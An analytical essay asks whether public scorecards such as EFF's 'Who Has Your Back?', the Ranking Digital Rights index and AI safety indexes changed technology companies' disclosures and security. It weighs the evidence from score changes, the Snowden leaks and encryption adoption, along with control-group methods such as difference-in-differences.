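# Do public scorecards make technology companies more secure and more transparent?

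## What scorecards are and how to tell whether they work

A scorecard is a published comparison that grades named companies against the same list of criteria. Some publishers call theirs an index, a ranking or a star rating. Each criterion is called an indicator, for example "publishes the number of government data requests". Since 2011, advocacy groups and university researchers have graded technology companies on how they handle users' data, how they respond to governments that want it, which posts they remove and, more recently, how they manage the risks of artificial intelligence. The publishers want to inform the public, and most also want the companies to change. Comparing one year's grades with the next isn't enough to show whether a grade caused a company to change.

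The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in the United States, started in April 2011. The first edition, EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2011), combined a petition to the largest internet companies with a chart of gold stars and half-stars on four criteria. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that Rebecca MacKinnon founded in 2013, followed with a more elaborate index of internet and telecommunications companies. The newest scorecards grade AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, names several others in the same field. The main ones, with their dates:

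- *Who Has Your Back?*, EFF's ratings on government data requests: 2011 to 2017.
- The index of Ranking Digital Rights, on freedom of expression and privacy: 2015, every year from 2017 to 2020, 2022, 2025 (platforms only) and 2026 (telecoms only).
- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics grade what AI developers reveal about their main models: October 2023, May 2024 and 2025.
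- AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's tracker of how AI companies work to avert catastrophic risks: last updated in September 2025.
- SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers publish which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what safeguards these trigger: updated in July 2026.
- The AI Safety Index: fourth edition in July 2026.

### How a score is built

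EFF used the simplest method, a star for each criterion a company met. *Who Has Your Back?* (2014) gave one star for a transparency report, a company's periodic publication of figures on government demands for user data or on content it removed. To earn it, a company had to publish useful data on how often governments had asked for user data and how often it had handed the data over.

Ranking Digital Rights divides each indicator into smaller questions, which it calls elements. Under the rules in Ranking Digital Rights' *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020), full disclosure on an element earns 100 points, partial disclosure 50, and a missing or negative answer 0. Elements that don't apply to a company drop out of the sum. The first indicator, G1, has three elements: a clear commitment to human rights including freedom of expression, one including privacy, and one covering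 the company's algorithmic systems. Take an invented company with clear statements on the first two and a vague sentence about the third. Its score on G1 is

(100 + 100 + 50) / 3 = 83.3.

Suppose the scorecard had only one indicator besides G1, covering figures on government demands for data, and the company published none. It would score 0 on that indicator and 41.7 overall. If its lawyers then rewrote the vague sentence about algorithms clearly, G1 would rise to 100 and the overall score to 50. The real index averages 58 indicators, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards*, so the same rewrite would add only about 0.3 points.

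The AI Safety Index depends more on judgement. The Future of Life Institute sorts 37 indicators into six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence on these indicators and give each company a letter grade in each domain. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the institute averages the grades.

### Disclosure and practice

The invented company above gained eight points on its two-indicator scorecard by editing a web page, though its engineers may have changed nothing. Disclosure is what a company makes public about its policies and conduct, and practice is what it actually does. A company's practice can be better or worse than its disclosures suggest.

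AT&T is the usual example of a company whose disclosure is better than its practice. It ranked first among telecoms in Ranking Digital Rights' 2017 index because it published detailed information on security and government requests. Human Rights Watch's *Tech Companies Must Earn User Trust* (2017) contrasted that rank with a decade of reports suggesting that AT&T had helped the US National Security Agency (NSA) violate privacy on a mass scale. Yahoo's practice, by contrast, was better than it could disclose. It spent years fighting a surveillance demand in a secret court, but EFF gave it no star for this in several editions of its scorecard because a gag order kept Yahoo from telling anyone.

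Publishers don't grade companies' practices directly, mostly because outsiders can't observe them. Researchers can read a company's privacy policy, but they can't inspect its data centres or watch its lawyers respond to the police. EFF wrote that it "cannot and do[es] not evaluate secret surveillance". Ranking Digital Rights lets companies comment on their draft results but changes a score only when they can point to a public document. The Future of Life Institute says that it has to assume official company reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell a company with poor safeguards from one that merely says little about them. It leaves out how much AI developers spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish this.

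Some indicators avoid this problem. When an indicator measures whether a company publishes a transparency report, a company that starts publishing one has become more transparent, though not necessarily more careful with user data. A few publishers also test products themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, that measures how often AI models follow hidden malicious instructions. The results are evidence about practice, but they show how a product behaves, not how the company behind it is run.

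### How a grade could change a company

According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Theory of Change*, companies improve their disclosures and policies in response to their index results, partly to protect their reputation in the media and partly to show good faith towards users. Maréchal (2015), who later joined the group's staff, explained the process in more detail in an early essay, *Ranking Digital Rights*. In this account, the index draws attention to poor performers, who then have until the next edition to improve, while high performers get good press. Customers can also choose services by their grades, which gives companies a commercial reason to care about them. The Future of Life Institute also relies on companies' concern for their reputation. It argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and that visible comparisons should create "reputational pressure" in the other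 direction.

A scorecard can also serve as a checklist. Maréchal expected companies to act more readily if given concrete steps than if left to work out the answers themselves. This should matter most where a privacy lawyer or security engineer already wants the change and needs a specific outside request to show a manager. Checklists work with little shame involved, and can do so before any grade is public. Gutermuth (2018), in *Scaling research and impacting change*, pointed out that companies use their draft results to spot policies they "can easily disclose or improve upon", and a policy that is easy to disclose is often one the company already has.

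Investors are supposed to add pressure. Ranking Digital Rights expects them to use its data when they vet companies and decide which shares to hold, and it developed its first index with Sustainalytics, a firm that rates companies for investors. Maréchal cited divestment from apartheid South Africa as a precedent. Lawmakers can also use the indicators when they write rules. Maréchal also expected the index to show which national laws keep companies from scoring well, and thought a government might repeal such a law if it saw its own firms losing ground to foreign rivals.

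Finally, companies copy each other. Gutermuth noted that Kakao, a South Korean internet company, wrote a blog post advertising its leading results on several indicators. Competitors can read both such a post and the ranking's open methodology. In its *Digital Inclusion Benchmark Methodology* (2020), for a separate ranking of digital companies, the World Benchmarking Alliance counted on this "peer-to-peer learning" and invited companies outside the ranking to assess themselves.

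All of these routes lead to better disclosure more directly than to better practice. A company can engage in cosmetic compliance, changing what it publishes to earn a better score without changing what it does. Ranking Digital Rights responds that once a policy is public, outside researchers can test whether the company follows it, and the fear of exposure should keep practice in line. But the group leaves that testing to others. New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Spotlights Corporate Practices Around Privacy, Freedom of Expression* (2015), the press release for the first index, said that the project "does not track the implementation of policies". Whether better policies lead to better practice therefore depends on others having the time, money and access to check.

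### Other reasons for a better score

In 2013 EFF attorney Marcia Hofmann said that transparency reports had become standard practice among major technology companies "since we started issuing this report in 2011". Her statement describes only the order of events. EFF's stars may have helped cause the change, but at least four other things can raise a score after a scorecard appears.

The most obvious alternative explanation is a common shock, an event that affects many companies at once. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. Customers around the world learned how much data American companies were passing on, and they were angry at companies EFF had never rated as well as those it had. The next year EFF itself judged that the policy changes it was recording were "likely a reaction" to the leaks.

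A new law, or the relaxation of an old one, can also lead companies to disclose more. By 2014 the US government had begun to let companies publish limited figures on national security requests, which they previously had to leave out of their reports. A company that published such figures that year may only have been waiting for permission. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2026 RDR Index* (2026) suggested that gains among telecoms in Africa, Asia and Latin America may reflect reporting standards that spread from a European Union directive on corporate sustainability. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process* commits the group to grading what companies do "regardless of the reason", so its scores make no allowance for such influences.

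Scores also move when the publisher changes the criteria. If an indicator with two elements gains a third, a company that had full marks but doesn't meet the new element falls from 100 to 67 without changing anything. In 2020, new standards on algorithms and targeted advertising lowered most companies' total scores, even though some of those companies had improved, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology*. New criteria can also raise scores. Until 2014, EFF gave its star for political advocacy to members of a particular coalition for privacy law reform. That year it began giving the star for public opposition to mass surveillance instead, a position that EFF said every company it tracked could take.

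The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the company had already planned the change. Days before the 2018 index appeared, YouTube released a report on how it enforced its content rules, the kind of disclosure that Ranking Digital Rights had been asking for. Gutermuth called the report a significant step forward. YouTube can't have been responding to the published 2018 grades, but it may have been responding to the 2017 edition or to the draft results that companies see in advance. It may also have been working on the report for its own reasons.

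In 2015, Maréchal listed the effectiveness of rankings and scorecards as a subject for future research and warned that causes would be hard to establish. She did note that large foundations kept paying for rankings, which suggested that donors, at least, thought they worked.

### Comparing with companies that nobody scored

Researchers deal with these rivals by looking at a control group: comparable organisations that were not scored, or did not learn their score, and so show what would have happened anyway. Suppose a team grades two sets of firms on the same list in two different years but publishes the grades of only one set. The scored firms rise from 40 to 55. The unscored firms rise from 40 to 50. (The numbers are invented.) A plain before-and-after comparison would credit the scorecard with 15 points, yet the unscored firms gained 10 without it. The estimated effect is

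(55 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 15 − 10 = 5 points.

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among comparable unscored organisations from the change among scored ones over the same period. The two groups don't need to start at the same level. If the unscored organisations had gone from 30 to 40, the answer would still be 5.

The calculation assumes that without the scorecard both groups would have moved by the same amount. This is doubtful for technology companies. Ranking Digital Rights picks companies with huge numbers of users and global reach, and the Future of Life Institute picks the developers of the most capable AI models. The ungraded firms are smaller and attract less press. A scandal like the Snowden leaks would probably put more pressure on Google than on a regional email provider, and the calculation would wrongly count Google's stronger reaction as an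 effect of its grade.

The estimate can also be too low, because two of the routes to influence reach unscored firms. Suppose the unscored firms gained 4 of their 10 points by copying scored rivals. Without the scorecard they would have gained 6, so the true effect on the scored firms is 9 points, not 5. A law inspired by the scorecard would raise both groups equally, so the estimate would not include its effect.

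Random assignment is the best protection against the first kind of error. If researchers randomly choose which organisations receive a published score, and there are enough organisations, planned changes and exposure to scandals should be spread about evenly across both groups. Random assignment does not by itself prevent copying.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

The kinds of evidence available differ in how many of the rival explanations they can exclude. The table puts the strongest first.

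| Evidence | Common shock or new law | Changed criteria | Change already planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Excluded | Excluded if both groups face the same list | Excluded, apart from chance |
| Difference-in-differences without random assignment | Excluded if both groups were equally exposed | Excluded if both groups face the same list | Only if such plans were equally common in both groups |
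| A company's testimony about why it made a specific change | Only on the company's word | Excluded, if the change itself is documented | Only on the company's word |
| Repeated scores on unchanged criteria | Not excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Repeated scores on changing criteria | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

How much weight to give companies' testimony is debatable. A manager who says that a particular indicator prompted a particular policy is giving evidence about causes, which a series of scores can't provide. But companies have reason to flatter the people who grade them, and scorecard publishers have reason to collect the flattering cases and leave out the rest. An internal email or dated draft from the time would be much stronger evidence than a remark made afterwards.

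Even a well-designed study can only show effects on the outcomes it measured. A perfect experiment that counted only published policies could show whether scorecards affect disclosure, but not whether they make companies more secure. To find that out, researchers have to test products or networks directly.

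## Scores before and after: EFF's ratings on government data requests, 2011 to 2017

From 2011 to 2017, EFF graded American internet and telephone companies on what they promised to do when a government asked for a customer's data. The companies' published policies improved a great deal. In the fifth edition of its report, in 2015, EFF wrote that practices it had singled out early on were now industry standards, and that it was "proud of the role our annual report played".

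This claim can be partly tested because EFF published its third edition on 30 April 2013, about five weeks before newspapers began publishing the Snowden documents. Its scores show where each company stood just before the biggest event to affect all of them in this period.

### How EFF awarded the stars

The campaign grew out of a court fight over a secret government order for data on three Twitter users, issued in an investigation of WikiLeaks, the publisher of leaked documents. According to EFF (2011), Twitter fought the secrecy and won the right to tell the users, who could then look for a lawyer. EFF asked other companies to promise their users the same notice.

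The other practices on the 2011 list were also already in use at one or more companies. Google published figures on government demands, Twitter published its guidelines for police, Yahoo had resisted a demand in court, and members of the Digital Due Process coalition were lobbying Congress to update electronic privacy law. EFF chose them deliberately for that reason, which kept its demands realistic. But that choice makes it harder to show that the scorecard caused other companies to adopt the practices, because a practice with an early adopter may spread without anyone scoring it.

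EFF began with twelve companies: the three largest American providers in each of social networking, webmail and internet service, plus Apple, Amazon and Skype. Dropbox joined in June 2011 after a public vote. EFF called the exercise a "race to the top" and promised to update its chart whenever a company improved. On 31 May, EFF (2012) released the second edition, which added a full written report.

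For each report, EFF's staff read companies' terms of service, privacy policies, transparency reports and police guidelines, and checked court records. They then told each company what they had found and invited it to supply evidence of better practices. Some companies gained stars this way without doing anything new. Comcast earned one in 2012 by telling EFF that it had fought a tax agency's demand in 2003. Myspace had no stars when the 2013 report came out. Two weeks later it had three, after pointing EFF to guidelines it had already published and to a 2007 court case.

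| Edition | Companies rated | Criteria | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 12 (13 from June) | 4 | 0 |
| May 2012 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| April 2013 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| May 2014 | 26 | 6 | 9 |
| June 2015 | 24 | 5 | 9 |
| 2017 | 26 | 5 | 9 |

EFF rated gig economy companies in its 2016 edition, and in 2018 and 2019 it graded how companies handle content removal instead of government data requests.

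In 2014, EFF made one of its six stars easier to earn. In 2013, the star had required a public record of the company resisting a demand in court. EFF now also accepted a general statement that the company had done so, because gag orders often keep companies from giving details. Apple, CREDO Mobile, Dropbox and Facebook each earned all six stars, one of them through such a statement.

In 2015 EFF made its ratings harder to score well on. It combined three older criteria (requiring a warrant for the content of messages, publishing a transparency report and publishing police guidelines) into a single star for "industry-accepted best practices". Companies also had to promise to notify users later if an emergency or a gag order had prevented them from doing so at the time. EFF added stars for disclosing how long a company keeps deleted data, for disclosing how often governments ask it to remove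 content, and for opposing backdoors, which are deliberate weaknesses that would let a government into a product. In 2017 EFF added two more criteria, which required companies to forbid outside developers to collect user data for government surveillance and to commit to making the FBI defend its gag orders before a judge.

Nine companies earned full marks in 2014, nine in 2015 and nine in 2017, but only CREDO, Dropbox and Sonic, a Californian internet provider, did so all three times. In a year-end review, EFF (2015) noted that more than one-third of companies earned every star in 2015, compared with none in 2011. The comparison is encouraging but rough, because the criteria had changed.

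### Three practices over time

Tracking individual criteria avoids some of this trouble. The table shows the number and share of rated companies that met each criterion. Where EFF gave no total, the count comes from its company entries.

| Criterion | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a transparency report | 1 of 13 (8%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 7 of 18 (39%) | 20 of 26 (77%) | at least 23 of 24 (96%) |
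| Promises to notify users | 1 of 13 (8%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 7 of 18 (39%) | 20 of 26 (77%) | 15 of 24 (63%), stricter test |
| Requires a warrant for content | not scored | not scored | 12 of 18 (67%) | 23 of 26 (88%) | at least 23 of 24 (96%) |

Google had a half-star for notice in 2011 and 2012, which the table leaves out. The 2013 figure for warrants includes Myspace's correction.

The warrant row is the weakest evidence of EFF's influence. Two-thirds of the companies already had the policy when EFF first scored it. EFF had taken the idea partly from Facebook, which had such a policy before EFF began scoring it, and partly from a 2010 federal appeals court ruling that the US constitution protects stored email. That ruling bound only part of the country, but companies elsewhere could follow it too. Amazon received its first warrant star in 2014, but EFF based it on what an Amazon executive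 had told Congress in 2010, so this later gain does not reflect a new policy.

The other two rows reflect changes in the list of companies as well as changes at the companies. LinkedIn, Sonic and the storage provider SpiderOak joined the list in 2012 and met both criteria that year, accounting for three of the four companies gained in each row. The scorecard may still have influenced them. Sonic and SpiderOak had asked EFF to rate them, and they published transparency reports on 13 April and 7 May 2012, only weeks before the edition appeared. Companies that ask to be rated have reason to prepare, but they're also the most likely to have met the criteria anyway.

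A steadier measure comes from the twelve companies that EFF rated in all four of its first editions. (Skype became part of Microsoft.)

| Of the same twelve companies | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish police guidelines | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Publish a transparency report | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Promise to notify users | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Police guidelines spread at about the same speed before and after the Snowden leaks. Twice as many companies began publishing transparency reports in the year of the leaks as in the previous two years combined. Only one more company promised to notify users of data requests in the two years to April 2013, but five did in about the next twelve months. Comparing only the 2011 and 2015 editions would show all three practices spreading but hide these differences in timing.

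### What changed before the leaks

The police guidelines are good evidence that EFF's ratings influenced companies, because the leaks can't explain the early gains. Publishing the guidelines takes little effort, since many companies already have such a document for their own staff and the police and only need to put it online. EFF gave half a star for this in 2012 and a whole star in 2013. However, Myspace's guidelines were online before EFF noticed them, so the increase from three companies to seven is partly due to better record-keeping.

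Foursquare, a location-sharing app, is a more striking case. EFF added it to the list in 2012, gave it no stars and said publicly that it was disappointed. Eleven months later Foursquare had four stars. It had promised to notify users, published police guidelines, committed to requiring warrants and joined Digital Due Process. EFF had specifically asked for three of these four changes the year before, and no government surveillance scandal on the scale of the Snowden leaks had happened in between. Foursquare may have already planned some of the changes, as a young company writing its first formal policies would. Its progress then stopped. It still had no transparency report in 2014, and EFF dropped it from the list in 2015.

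Apple and Dropbox also met one of EFF's requests in the first months of the campaign, by joining the Digital Due Process coalition in September 2011. *Privacy Win* (Dissent, 2011), a post on a privacy blog, reproduces a statement by EFF lawyer Kevin Bankston welcoming the companies' agreement to this request, which was in EFF's petition. Joining a coalition is another easy step, and the coalition may have been recruiting members itself.

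Other companies did not improve despite EFF's criticism year after year. Verizon had no stars in 2011, 2012 or 2013, and AT&T had one in each of those years. Google lost its half-star in 2013 after replacing an informal promise to notify users "whenever we can" with a formal policy of doing so "when appropriate". If the scorecard had been enough to make large companies improve, more of them should have done so after two years of bad grades.

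### Apple and Yahoo

In April 2013, Apple and Yahoo each had one star, Apple for its coalition membership and Yahoo for resisting a demand for a user's email in a case that ended in 2010. By May 2014 both companies had all six stars, and in 2015 both had all five on the revised list. Judged by scores alone, they are the strongest evidence for EFF's method.

Apple had reason to care about its grade. The 2013 edition led to headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *EFF Ranks Apple Lower Than Comcast for Data Protection*, an unwelcome comparison for a maker of expensive phones. Weeks later, leaked documents named Apple and Yahoo among nine companies supplying data under PRISM, an NSA programme that collected data from internet companies. Apple's new policies came after both the poor grade and the PRISM scandal.

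Apple published its first transparency report in November 2013, and EFF promptly promised it a star in the next edition. Apple also wrote in the report that any agency wanting customers' content must get a court order. EFF awarded Apple the warrant star based on this sentence, although EFF's own definition requires a warrant based on probable cause, and US law also has court orders that are easier to obtain than such a warrant. Apple then earned another star by joining a coalition of technology companies against bulk data collection.

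EFF's influence is easier to see in two of the others, Apple and Google. EFF scored Apple's promise to notify users before Apple had published it, quoting the wording from a forthcoming policy. Apple also earned the court star for a line it was about to add to its transparency report, saying that it had challenged court orders during the past year. By giving EFF unpublished wording, Apple showed that it was paying attention to the score. Google likewise earned back its notice star with a policy that it planned to publish two months after the scorecard came out. These cases don't show whether Apple and Google would have written similar policies without EFF, but they do suggest that EFF's criteria affected the timing and the wording.

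The press noticed the result. On the day EFF published its report, MacRumors' *EFF Report Highlights Apple's Efforts to Protect Consumer Data, Increase Transparency* (2014) repeated EFF's praise for a "remarkable" year of improvement.

Yahoo's score rose over the same period. It had published a transparency report by November 2013, and by May 2014 it had promised to notify users, committed to requiring warrants, released guidelines for police and joined the same coalition as Apple. Its fight in the secret surveillance court, which it could discuss from July 2013, didn't raise its score because it already had the star for fighting in court from the email case.

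### Which companies moved after June 2013

In 2014 EFF itself gave most of the credit to the leaks. It made its stronger claim for its own report a year later.

The scores allow a rough check on how much the leaks mattered. Nine of the 18 companies rated in April 2013 had three stars or fewer, so they had room to improve, and all were rated on the same criteria. The first leaked documents that newspapers published named four of them. Apple, Facebook and Yahoo appeared in the material on PRISM, and Verizon was the subject of a court order for its customers' call records. The other five were Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Myspace and Tumblr.

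Over the next year Apple and Yahoo gained five stars each, Verizon four and Facebook three. In the other group Tumblr gained two, AT&T and Comcast one each, and Amazon and Myspace none. The averages are

(5 + 5 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 4.25 stars for the companies in the first leaks,

(2 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.8 stars for the rest.

Being scored can't by itself explain a gap of almost three and a half stars, since all nine companies were on the scorecard. The exposure of the first four is the more likely reason. Nine companies are too few to establish this, and the groups differ in other ways. For instance, AT&T's cooperation with the NSA had been public knowledge since 2006, so the 2013 leaks revealed less about it that was new. Tumblr, which gained the most in the second group, had just become part of Yahoo.

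EFF may still have played an important part if the leaks gave companies a motive to act and companies used the scorecard as a checklist. That would fit how Apple filled its gaps line by line. It would also mean that the scorecard might have had much less effect in a year without such leaks, as seems to have happened with Apple, Yahoo and Verizon in 2012.

The eight companies that EFF added in 2014 are the closest thing to an unscored group, because EFF had never published a grade for them. Seven of the eight (88%) already promised to notify users of data requests, compared with 13 of the 18 companies EFF had rated before (72%). Five of the eight (63%) published transparency reports, compared with 15 of the 18 (83%). EFF had contacted the new companies before publication, so they aren't a clean control group. Wickr, a secure messaging service, had a transparency report dated 9 May 2014 and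 police guidelines dated 12 May, days before EFF published on 15 May. EFF also chose some organisations that were likely to do well, including the Internet Archive, a digital library that it had represented in court against a secret FBI demand.

Looser rules on reporting national security requests also contributed. These requests include National Security Letters, which are FBI demands for customer records that normally come with a gag order and don't need a judge's approval. Apple's November 2013 report gave an exact number for Britain, 127 requests, but only a range of 1,000 to 2,000 for the United States, because the government insisted on combining police and national security requests. In January 2014, in a settlement with several internet companies, the government agreed to let companies publish the number of each type of national security request in bands of 1,000, starting at zero.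 A company that combined all the types could use bands of 250.

In April 2013 EFF praised two companies, Google and Microsoft, for publishing figures on National Security Letters. In May 2014 it listed 17 companies whose reports covered national security requests. The settlement surely explains part of this increase. It can't explain why transparency reports spread in general, because EFF's star required only general figures on government demands, and seven companies had earned it before the leaks. Apple, Facebook and Yahoo also published their first reports in 2013, before the settlement. Comcast's first report fits the settlement's timing better, since it came out in March 2014, although Comcast could have published police figures years earlier.

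### A year's warning

The first wave of reaction to the leaks was almost two years old by 2015, so changes that year are better evidence of EFF's influence. Of the 21 companies in both the 2014 and 2015 editions, 15 required warrants and published both transparency reports and police guidelines in 2014, and all 21 did in 2015. The six that caught up were Adobe, Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Snapchat and Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. (Wikimedia had told EFF in 2014 that its first transparency report was coming in July, so that report was already under way.) EFF's total of 23 out of 24 slightly overstates the improvement, because EFF had dropped Foursquare, Myspace and the Internet Archive, each of which had lacked at least one of the three practices.

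Amazon is the most suggestive case. It had been on the list since 2011, and in 2014 EFF complained that it had "stayed largely silent" while its competitors responded to the leaks. According to EFF, Amazon released its first transparency report days before the 2015 edition. EFF had told companies about the new criteria months earlier. Nate Cardozo, an EFF lawyer, told the Daily Dot that many companies had changed their policies over the previous couple of months to meet the criteria, and he singled out Amazon.

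This account comes from EFF, which published the scorecard and had a stake in the answer. EFF has used the report to ask for donations, telling supporters that its members make the work possible. But the timing doesn't depend on EFF's account, and a leak two years earlier is a poor alternative explanation for Amazon's change. That change was also modest: Threatpost's *Major Carriers AT&T, Verizon Continue to Lag in EFF Privacy Report* noted that Amazon's report contained little information. EFF's star required companies to publish a report but did little to ensure that it was detailed.

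Fifteen of the 24 companies met the stricter rule on notice. EFF had told companies about it a year ahead because it knew that the larger ones would need to change their engineering and workflow. To comply, a company has to keep a record of every gagged request, track when each gag expires and then write to the user. Google didn't meet the rule, and neither did Twitter, whose fight for its users had inspired the criterion. Both lost their star despite more than a year of urging by EFF.

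WhatsApp, which Facebook had recently bought, also had a year's warning but earned only one star, for Facebook's public opposition to backdoors. Advance notice seems to have worked best when a company could comply by publishing a document.

### The telephone companies

AT&T, Comcast and Verizon allow a partial comparison, because they were on the same scorecard when the same leaks came out. In 2017 each of them had one star, as did T-Mobile. AT&T also had one star in 2011, so judging by its star count, seven years of scoring appears to have had no effect on it.

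The star count is misleading because EFF changed its criteria. AT&T earned its 2013 star for belonging to Digital Due Process, which EFF stopped counting the next year. TechSpot reported that its 2015 star was for the combined category of best practices, which required publishing a transparency report and police guidelines and demanding a warrant for content. AT&T had done none of these in April 2013. By 2017, all four telephone companies published transparency reports and required warrants, but EFF had raised its standards and still put them in last place. EFF acknowledged both practices in the press release that announced the ranking.

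They never promised to notify their customers. Between April 2013 and May 2014 the two industries diverged on this while moving together on reports:

| Companies rated since 2011 | Reports, 2013 | Reports, 2014 | Notice, 2013 | Notice, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine internet companies | 4 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Three telephone companies | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A transparency report takes a telephone company some staff time to produce and gives police little to object to. If the company promises to notify customers about government data requests, it has to warn people the police may be investigating, and companies that handle thousands of wiretaps and warrants every year work with the police constantly. The pattern fits the idea that scorecards and scandals together can get companies to publish information, but that companies are more reluctant to commit to acting.

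The telephone companies are a flawed control group because EFF scored them too. The comparison shows only that the same scorecard and the same leaks produced different results in different industries. The industries also differ in relevant ways. In 2008, Congress gave AT&T retroactive legal immunity for its part in NSA surveillance, which ended a lawsuit that EFF had brought against it, and a company in that position may not care much about EFF's opinion. In 2017, EFF wrote that the telecom industry had mostly "erred on the side of prioritizing government requests", as Angela Moscaritolo reported in PCMag.

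Telephone companies can meet EFF's criteria, however. CREDO and Sonic both received full marks in 2014, 2015 and 2017. They are much smaller than AT&T, and CREDO campaigns against surveillance laws, so they probably attract customers who want these policies.

### National editions in Latin America and Spain

EFF's partner groups have also published national editions in Latin America and Spain, titled *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* ("Who defends your data?"). Scoring began in different years in different countries, so companies in countries that did not yet have a scorecard could in principle serve as a control group. If policies improved in each country soon after its first edition, rather than everywhere at once, a single event affecting all the countries would be an unlikely cause.

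The published scores aren't enough to settle this. A company has no score for the years before its country's first edition, so a researcher would have to recover its old policies from web archives and grade them on the same criteria. Multinational groups also make it harder to compare scored and unscored countries. Telefónica operates in Spain and several Latin American countries, and if it rewrote its policy for the whole group after a bad grade in one country, its companies in unscored countries would improve too. A rise from one national edition to the next therefore has the same weakness as a rise in EFF's American scores.

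### What the companies did

Most of EFF's stars rewarded disclosure, but the star for fighting in court rewarded conduct, and little of that conduct can be credited to the scorecard. Comcast's case dated from 2003, Google's refusal to hand over search records from 2006, and Yahoo's and Myspace's cases from 2007, all before EFF started grading companies. Some later fights took place while the companies were on the list, including Google's challenge to a National Security Letter and Microsoft's resistance to a warrant for data stored in Ireland. But those companies had large legal and commercial interests at stake, and EFF never claimed that a star was their motive. The scorecard probably did more to get companies to talk about old cases than to get them to bring new ones.

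The promise to notify users is also about conduct, but EFF graded only whether companies made the promise. It could not count how many users a company notified before the police received their data. Outsiders could check whether a company kept its promise only if it published both the number of notices it sent and the number of demands it received.

Transparency reports show some of what companies do in practice. Verizon disclosed about 14,500 warrants for stored content and 1,500 wiretap orders in a single year, and Apple reported how often it had objected to requests or withheld data. Outsiders can use figures like these to compare how often companies resist. They can't easily find out whether publication made companies resist more or governments ask for less, because there are usually no public figures from before a company's first transparency report.

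A company could also score highly while treating its users poorly. Uber earned every star in 2017. Tom's Hardware's *EFF Updates 'Who Has Your Back?' Report On Tech Companies* called this a surprise, since Uber had tracked users' locations without consent and repeatedly looked up their data without good reason. The score was still consistent with EFF's criteria, which covered how Uber would respond to government demands for data and never included Uber's own use of it.

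## Rating security features: EFF's encryption scorecards

In November 2013 EFF began to grade companies' security engineering as well as their legal policies. Its "Encrypt the Web" chart covered large internet companies, and a year later its Secure Messaging Scorecard covered apps for chat, email and calls. A company that turns on encryption changes its practice, so these scorecards could in principle show an effect on security itself.

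### Five measures in "Encrypt the Web"

The chart followed a leak about MUSCULAR, an NSA programme that tapped the fibre-optic lines between the data centres of companies such as Google and Yahoo. The NSA didn't have to ask the companies' lawyers for anything, so a promise to demand a warrant was no protection. EFF (2013) surveyed 18 companies over three weeks about five measures:

- Encrypted data-centre links protect data that a company moves between its own sites.
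- HTTPS encrypts the connection between a user's browser and a website.
- HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security) tells the browser to refuse unencrypted connections to that website, so that an attacker can't trick it into using one.
- Forward secrecy keeps someone who steals a company's encryption key from using it to read messages recorded earlier.
- STARTTLS encrypts email on its way between two providers' servers, but only if both support it.

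At first publication, Dropbox, Google, Sonic and SpiderOak had all five marks, including the one for forward secrecy. Threatpost reported that those four, Twitter and Yahoo had the mark for data-centre links. Most of the 18 companies supported HTTPS, fewer than half supported HSTS, and fewer still supported STARTTLS. AT&T, Comcast and Verizon had no marks. By April 2014, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo also had all five marks, bringing the total to eight companies.

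The doubling overstates how much the companies had done, because EFF gave the same mark for a "concrete plan" as for a finished change. In EFF's April 2014 version, Microsoft had full marks although four of its five measures were still planned or in progress. EFF logged what companies told it, which makes it possible to compare some promises with what followed:

| Company | What it told EFF or announced | What EFF later recorded |
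|---|---|---|
| Facebook | November 2013: working on data-centre links and STARTTLS | STARTTLS by June 2014 |
| Microsoft | December 2013: would add the four measures it lacked | STARTTLS and forward secrecy on Outlook.com by July 2014 |
| Tumblr | November 2013: HTTPS that year, HSTS by 2014 | HTTPS as an optional setting by March 2014 |
| Automattic (WordPress.com) | June 2014: HTTPS for all its blogs by the end of the year | Still planned in November 2014 |

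Twitter added STARTTLS in March 2014, and Yahoo announced several improvements in April. EFF last updated the chart in November 2014, when it still listed encryption of data-centre links as in progress at Facebook and Microsoft, and HSTS as planned at Microsoft and Yahoo. The chart may have missed some finished work, because it still listed Tumblr's HTTPS as due in the second quarter of 2014, which had already passed.

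### Did the chart cause the changes?

In June 2014 EFF named Yahoo, Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook as companies that had adopted STARTTLS since the chart appeared. EFF believed "most or all" had done so because of the chart.

Twitter fits this claim best. It lacked only the mark for STARTTLS, and it added the feature within four months, even though Techdirt's *Which Major Companies Actually Encrypt Your Data* had argued that the gap hardly mattered because Twitter didn't offer email to the public. The change protected users, because the emails Twitter sends them can include their private messages.

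The MUSCULAR leak is a strong rival explanation, especially for the encryption of data-centre links, because it exposed that exact weakness. It explains STARTTLS less directly, although STARTTLS also protects against tapped cables. EFF's 2014 review mentions other pressures. Google began to favour encrypted sites in its search results, and CloudFlare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, gave its customers free HTTPS. A coalition that included EFF also ran the Reset the Net campaign, and Automattic made its promise as part of it.

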